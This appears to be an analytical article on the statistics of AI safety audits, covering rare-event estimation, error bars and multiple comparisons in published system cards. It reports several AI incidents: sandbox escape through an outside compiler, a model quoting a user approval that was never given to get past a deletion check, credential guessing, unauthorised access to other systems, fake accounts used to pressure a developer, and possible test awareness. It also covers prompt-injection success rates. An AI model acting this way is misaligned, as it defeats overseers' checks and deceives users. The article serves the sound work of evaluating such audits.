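Angell and colleagues got better results from a similar forecast. They had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, estimated the risk of each version, and used a random 30% of the versions to predict the worst case among the rest. The predictions were close, but nearly every request had rewordings in both groups, so this shows little about kinds of request that the test left out. For one request, rewording alone raised Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

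### Provoking the behaviour

Scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave produce far more misbehaviour, but the resulting rate applies only to those scenarios. Suppose one real situation in 1,000 contains a certain temptation, and the model gives in to it 20% of the time and never misbehaves otherwise. The model then misbehaves in 0.02% of real situations, and an auditor sampling ordinary situations would need about 15,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it misbehave at least once. Ten runs of the tempting situation would give an 89% chance.

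To estimate the rate in real use, the auditor also needs to know how common the temptation is in real traffic and how often the model misbehaves without it. The rate without the temptation is no easier to measure than before. If 1,000 runs without the temptation showed no misbehaviour, that rate could still be 0.3%, which is 15 times the total rate in this example.

OpenAI's results show that failure rates on provocative tests can be a poor guide to rates in real use. Its "challenging prompts" are real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed violent content on 16.9% of them and disallowed sexual content on 6.7%. In real use, sexual content was about eight times as common as violent content, at 110 and 14 cases per 100,000 replies. The test rate was therefore about 1,200 times the real rate for violent content and about 60 times for sexual content, so no single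 conversion factor would work. For help with non-violent crimes, the model had no failures on the challenging prompts but 11 per 100,000 replies in real use, so a lack of failures on provocative tests doesn't prove that a behaviour is rare.

Researchers with access to a model's internals can make a behaviour more likely and then correct exactly for the change. Angell and colleagues altered their models' internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then weighted each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. A harmful answer that the change made 100 times as likely counts as one hundredth of a hit. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. However, the estimate is for one fixed request and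 doesn't measure how often users make it.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RARETRAP, a method that needs only the model's replies. It starts from random prompts, keeps those with the most severe results, searches for similar prompts with results at least as severe, and repeats. If each of four rounds keeps the worst tenth, the final group represents the worst one in 10,000 prompts. Eshra and colleagues used RARETRAP to find prompts that cause extremely long or repetitive output. They warn against reading its probabilities as rates in real use, because the probabilities refer to an artificial distribution of prompts built from another model's vocabulary.

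### Showing that a behaviour is rare

An auditor who doesn't flag a behaviour has failed to reject the null hypothesis that its propensity is at most 1%. This doesn't show that the behaviour is rare, since a test with one sample would hardly ever flag anything.

To show that a behaviour is rare, the auditor has to reverse the null hypothesis, as in an equivalence test, where the null is that the difference from the harmless level is large enough to matter. For a propensity, only the upper side matters, so the null becomes "the propensity is at least 5%", or whatever limit the auditor chooses in advance. The p-value is then the chance of getting this few hits or fewer if the propensity is exactly 5%. For no hits in ten samples, it is 0.95^10, or 60%. The p-value for the original null is 100%, so ten clean samples reject neither hypothesis, and the auditor should report the result as "undecided".

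A test that permits no hits needs the fewest samples, but many harmless behaviours would fail it. The table shows how many samples a 5% limit requires for each number of permitted hits.

| Hits allowed | Samples needed | Chance that a behaviour with a 1% propensity passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% |

Drug researchers face the same difficulty. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of 1,250 patients, enough to rule out a rate of liver problems above 2.4 per 1,000 if none occurred. But the researchers expected about 16 cases even if the drug caused none, so they added a comparison group. Similarly, if even a good model sometimes shows a behaviour, an auditor could compare the new model with an accepted older one.

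On a long list, the reversed test can need few samples per behaviour if the limit is loose. With a limit of 20%, no hits in ten samples gives a p-value of 11%, so nothing in the example audit passes. With 12 samples each, the p-value falls to 6.9%, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) at 10% would certify about 1,691 behaviours as below 20%, about 7 of them wrongly. Such weak evidence for each behaviour can be enough because nearly all of them really are rare.

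Williams and colleagues ran a reversed test on a much larger scale. Before looking at the data, they committed to testing whether GPT-5.4 showed any new type of misalignment above a certain rate in ChatGPT traffic. They assumed that there were at most ten new types and that their automated audit would detect any type that appeared at least ten times. In about 700,000 conversations, a type that occurs once in 35,000 would appear 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The risk of missing at least one of ten such types is therefore at most 5%. The audit found no new type, so under these assumptions any that existed occurred less than once in 35,000 conversations.

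Much depends on whether the audit would notice ten cases among 700,000. The only evidence so far that it would is one retrospective test, in which it detected "calculator hacking". GPT-5.1 had used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. That behaviour was relatively common, so detecting it is weak evidence that the audit would catch one that appeared only ten times.

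## What do published audits report, and how much can be read from it?

Anthropic's published audits give average scores with 95% intervals, which are good enough to compare two models on a broad dimension such as deception. The audits do not give the number of relevant runs for each specific behaviour, the judge's error rates or a correction for the number of comparisons. Without these, readers can't tell how far to trust a flag or a clean result.

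### What the error bars cover

In the Petri 2.0 results, Anthropic charts 12 selected dimensions and puts the rest in an appendix. It gives 95% intervals throughout but does not explain how it calculated them. The method matters because three judges scored each of a model's 362 transcripts. If the judges always agreed and the calculation treated all 1,086 scores as independent, the intervals would be 58% of their proper width and would contain the true average about 74% of the time. Averaging the three scores for each transcript before calculating the intervals would avoid this.

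Anthropic also doesn't explain how it calculated the intervals in its Mythos 5.1 card, so readers can't tell whether the intervals account for the fact that most scenarios were run twice.

Sampling error is only part of the uncertainty. The auditors in the 5.1 audit were Claude Mythos 5 and a version of it without safeguards. Mythos 5 was also the judge, so it scored its own transcripts when Anthropic compared it with Mythos 5.1. The audit section gives no error rates for this judge, and any mistake it makes consistently would affect all 4,100 sessions. Anthropic tested for one bias by telling models that the transcripts they were grading came from Claude. This made Mythos 5.1 slightly less strict, which had not happened with any model since Opus 4.7, so Mythos 5 probably doesn't have this bias. Petri's use of three judges from three companies still offers better protection against bias in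 any one judge.

The card also gives an example of how much the mix of situations matters. During Mythos 5.1's training, a classifier looked for runs in which the model used or searched for passwords and other credentials it shouldn't have. It flagged no runs in a fixed set of older training environments, but 0.43% of runs in the full mix, which included newer environments.

### Sixty metrics and no correction

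The 5.1 card defines 60 metrics for the audit, from fraud to warmth, and mainly compares Mythos 5.1 with Opus 5, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5. That makes 180 possible comparisons. If the models did not differ at all, about nine would still be significant at the 5% level. Anthropic describes some scores as "significantly" lower than others, but reports no p-values for the audit and mentions no correction for multiple comparisons.

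Petri 2.0 has the same problem. Anthropic tested Petri's realism improvements on ten models, which form 45 pairs. Comparing every pair on 12 dimensions would give 540 comparisons, of which 27 would be expected to be significant at the 5% level by chance.

Correcting for multiple comparisons would change the results little. A Bonferroni correction for 180 comparisons makes each confidence interval about 1.85 times as wide. For a misconduct rate of about 5% across 4,100 sessions, the margin of error would rise from 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points. Large differences between models would remain significant, though some of the differences Anthropic calls "slight" might not. The main finding, that Mythos 5.1 is slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour, needs less correction than the others because it concerns a catch-all metric that readers would check first.

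Readers also can't judge a difference by whether two intervals overlap. Suppose one model misbehaves in 5% of its 4,100 sessions and another in 6.2%. Their intervals, 4.3% to 5.7% and 5.5% to 6.9%, overlap, but the difference of 1.2 points is significant because its margin of error is 1.0 points. Since both models went through the same scenarios, the true margin is probably smaller. If their results in each scenario have a correlation of 0.5, it is 0.7 points. Publishing an interval for each difference would save readers from guessing.

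Anthropic also ran a smaller audit of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 with safety filters switched on, using about 720 sessions per model. Its intervals should be about 2.4 times as wide as those in the main audit, so the "minor regressions" Anthropic reports on several dimensions are weaker evidence than differences of the same size in the main audit.

Audit scores can be compared across releases only if the models were tested on the same scenarios. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best audit scores of any model to date. It also says that alignment testing now covers longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. If Anthropic added these to the audit, the ranking is valid only if the older models were tested on them too.

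### Two successes against five

The 5.1 card also reports tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads while working. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 computer-use scenarios, or 2,800 in total. It succeeded twice against Fable 5.1 and five times against Opus 5. Anthropic says this difference cannot be distinguished from noise, and a simple calculation supports that. If the models were equally vulnerable, each of the seven successes would be equally likely to have come against either one, and a split at least as uneven as five to two would occur 45% of the time.

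The table nevertheless highlights the best score in each column. According to its caption, the highlighting ignores the margin of error. Fable 5.1 has the lowest share of successful attempts, at 0.07% compared with 0.18% for Opus 5. Opus 5 has the fewest scenarios with at least one success, because all five successful attempts against it came from one scenario, while the two against Fable 5.1 came from different ones. The table therefore highlights a different model in each of these columns, although Anthropic itself regards the result as a tie. Highlighting every score that is statistically indistinguishable from the best would be better.

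The older Fable 5 did much worse, with 70 successful attacks across six of the 14 scenarios. The gap between 70 and Fable 5.1's 2 is far too large to be chance in these particular scenarios, but it is less certain that Fable 5.1 would also do better in new ones. An exact test comparing only the number of affected scenarios, six against two, gives a p-value of 0.21.

Readers also need to check which model produced the result. In a similar test on coding tasks, the attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1, but a safety classifier had diverted 95% of the answered requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. No attack succeeded among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The rule of three would put the upper limit on the attack success rate at about 0.8%, but these requests are not a random sample, because the classifier had removed those that looked most like cyberattacks.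 The result is therefore weak evidence of how Fable 5.1 would have handled the diverted requests.

Some errors are unrelated to sample size, and confidence intervals do not reveal them. Gray Swan, the company that developed the attacker, discovered that some models had been able to reason before answering in runs that earlier system cards labelled "without thinking", because a default setting had changed. Anthropic disclosed the error and published corrected figures in the 5.1 card.

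### How Anthropic follows up surprising results

Grok 4 stood out in the Petri 2.0 results for deceiving users. The Anthropic team read the transcripts and found that the model often took actions nobody had requested, then misrepresented them when questioned. Reading the transcripts is a good check on the judge, but it can't show how often the pattern would recur in new transcripts, because the team found it in the same ones that produced the high deception score.

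While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic noticed that some tasks showed the model a login screen without giving it a password, and rewarded it for guessing one. To investigate, Anthropic built a separate test from environments that had not shown this problem during training. Anthropic reports in the card that all its released models tried to guess credentials in 100% of the new runs, and that Mythos 5.1 attempted more serious workarounds in about 20%. This is much stronger evidence than the original observation, but the text doesn't give the number of runs. At 95% confidence, guessing in 10 out of 10 runs would show only that the true rate is above 74%, while 100 out of 100 would show that it is above 97%.

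Anthropic also gave Mythos 5 access to internal discussions and asked it to review a draft of the card's alignment section. The model described the draft as accurate but said it omitted a borderline audit result on a "sensitive-content" dimension. Anthropic replied that the result was within noise.

That is a reasonable ground for leaving out results if it is applied consistently. But the same card mentions that Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Mythos 5 on factual accuracy, "although within error bars", and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 card mentions a drop within the margin of error on election integrity. When cards discuss only some of their noisy results, readers can't tell whether small declines are more common than chance would produce. A table with every score and its interval would let them check.

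### Problems that the audit did not find

Testing by an outside partner, rather than Anthropic's audit, revealed that Fable 5.1 could read files outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The model could send code to a compiler that ran outside the sandbox, and in one of thousands of trials it used the compiler to retrieve files it should not have been able to access. The partner then searched its older results and found that Fable 5 had done the same thing in the same evaluation. Anthropic rates the incident low in severity, partly because the model didn't hide what it did and altered nothing outside the test.

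Anthropic's audit had little chance of finding this. It would have needed a scenario with the same weakness and, at a rate of one in thousands, far more than two runs of that scenario. Even with enough runs, an audit can miss a behaviour, as in the earlier case, where nobody noticed what Fable 5 was doing until the partner knew what to look for.

Anthropic has since added metrics for sandbox escapes and scenarios with impossible tasks. It lists seven blind spots in the audit, including very long tasks, teams of AI agents and languages other than English. Mythos 5 reviewed the draft and cited another, thin coverage of some rare but serious behaviours.

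Monitoring of real use can find what simulated scenarios miss, but its results also need careful reading. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found Fable 5.1 working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. In one case, the model got past a check that required the user's approval for deletions by quoting an approval the user had never written. Anthropic's card for the model doesn't give the total number of monitored completions, so readers can't work out how many cases there were. The percentage also leaves out any cases the monitoring missed.

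Even a very large search can miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests that were mistakenly connected to the internet. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the cases. It missed the fourth because the AI-driven search for relevant transcripts had not found the set that contained it.

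Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents and no others of similar severity. Finding all four is a useful check on the method, but at 95% confidence it shows only that the search catches more than 47% of such incidents. All four also came from the same partner's evaluations and the same kind of misconfiguration, so they are weak evidence about how well the search would find other kinds of incident.

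These incidents affected Anthropic's overall judgement more than the audit scores did. Mythos 5.1 had scored better than Mythos 5 on the audit, but in the 5.1 card Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to "low" from "very low", citing greater uncertainty after the disclosures.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because training had improved or because the models noticed the test. Repeating the test would not settle the question, because the rate of misbehaviour would be lower under either explanation.

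### Would these methods detect a higher risk?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in the company's models. One of its four supporting arguments is that Anthropic's alignment assessment would probably have found such misalignment. Three researchers at METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

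This objection is about statistical power. Suppose the probability of severe hidden misalignment is 10% before the assessment, and a safe model always passes. If the assessment would catch the problem 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the probability to about 1%. If it would catch the problem half the time, the probability falls only to about 5%, and if a fifth of the time, to about 8%. A clean result can therefore be reassuring or nearly worthless depending on the assessment's detection rate, which narrow intervals around the audit's scores don't measure.

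Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact the text, although METR says Anthropic made no redactions and the conclusions did not change. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who reads only the public report may therefore be too optimistic.

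Withheld information is less of a problem when an outside reviewer can say whether it matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

Readers also need to check what an outside evaluator tested. Anthropic's announcement of Opus 5.5 mentions METR's testing just before the model's record audit score, but METR (2026) looked at whether the model could greatly speed up AI research, and states that it did not try to assess the model's alignment. Other outside reviews cover only developers' documents, not the models themselves. For example, Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares several Anthropic cards with ones from OpenAI and Google for transparency and verifiability.

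OpenAI's simulation of ChatGPT conversations is a better example of how to report a clean result. OpenAI stated its assumptions along with the limit, so readers who disagree with an assumption can recalculate the limit.

### What a report should state

A reader needs five pieces of information to judge a flag or a clean result. The table shows how much of this information the 5.1 card gives for the automated audit.

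| Information | Why it matters | Mythos 5.1 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Number of behaviours and comparisons tested | Shows how many flags to expect by chance | 60 metrics, with no correction mentioned |
| Samples and scenarios for each behaviour | Determines the margin of error and the upper limit after no hits | Totals only: about 4,100 sessions and 2,100 scenarios |
| The judge's false alarms and misses | Either can outweigh sampling error | Not given |
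| How and when the auditor chose each hypothesis | A p-value is not valid if the same data suggested the hypothesis | Some metrics added after incidents; no dates for the rest |
| Results on fresh samples | Gives a rate that selection has not inflated | Not given for the audit's scores |

All this can fit into a few lines for a single flag. An entry in the example audit might read: "The behaviour, deleting a failing test and reporting success, was one of 2,000 on a list fixed in advance. The first ten runs, one in each of ten scenarios, produced two hits, and a human reader confirmed both. Fifty fresh runs, one in each of 50 new scenarios, produced 11 hits, or 22% (95% interval 13% to 35%)."

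An entry for a clean result should be just as specific: "There were no hits in ten runs, one in each of ten scenarios. If the judge misses nothing, the propensity in such scenarios is below 26% at 95% confidence. There were no fresh runs, and the result is undecided." If the judge had caught only half of the known cases in a test, the limit would rise to 52%.
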